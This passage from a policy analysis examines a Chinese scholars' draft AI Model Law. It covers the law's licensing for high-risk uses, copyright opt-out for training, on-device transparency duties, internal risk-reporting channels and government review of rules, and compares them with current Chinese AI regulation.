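HKU calls the draft law that Fu co-wrote an "expert suggestion draft", but doesn't give its date, its version or the names of the other drafters. More than one group of Chinese scholars has published a draft. A possible match is the AI Model Law, written by a group under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and published in three versions, in August 2023, April 2024 and March 2025. Concordia AI's account of the third version names Zhou but not Fu, so the match is unconfirmed. Even if Fu took part, the provisions are the group's joint proposals and don't show what Fu individually wanted.

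The Model Law would require licences for high-risk applications, whereas Article 17 applies to services that can influence the public. Depending on how the law defined high risk, a provider of medical AI could face a stricter procedure than it does now, while the kettle shop might need no licence. People who oppose lighter duties would probably welcome the licences but worry about services that didn't need one, since a general chatbot can give medical advice even if nobody sells it for that purpose.

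Open-source developers would gain more. Article 21 of the third version would let them train models on copyrighted online material unless its creators opted out, and Article 81 would shield companies from copyright liability under certain conditions. These provisions would give providers more freedom and certainty than the Interim Measures, which require them to respect intellectual property but do not define that duty. They would also shift work to writers and artists, who would have to learn of the rule and opt out. Alibaba, which releases open-source models, would benefit.

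Some provisions would add duties. Article 62 would require AI that runs on users' own devices to be more transparent and secure, a category that now includes the phone services in the CAC's latest filings. Article 70 would require developers, providers and users of AI to set up internal channels for reporting serious risks and legal violations, including deliberately distorted security assessment results, and would forbid retaliation against those who use them. This partly meets Selbst's concern about good faith, because an employee who knew that a chatbot company had hidden a flaw could report it internally and have some protection from retaliation.

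Article 24 of the Model Law would require the government to review its AI rules and change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety. Providers could use such a review to argue against overlapping assessments or for a clear fine-tuning threshold, while their opponents could ask for stronger checks after launch. The text described by Concordia AI does not settle which aim should prevail when a rule both slows a company down and makes its product safer.
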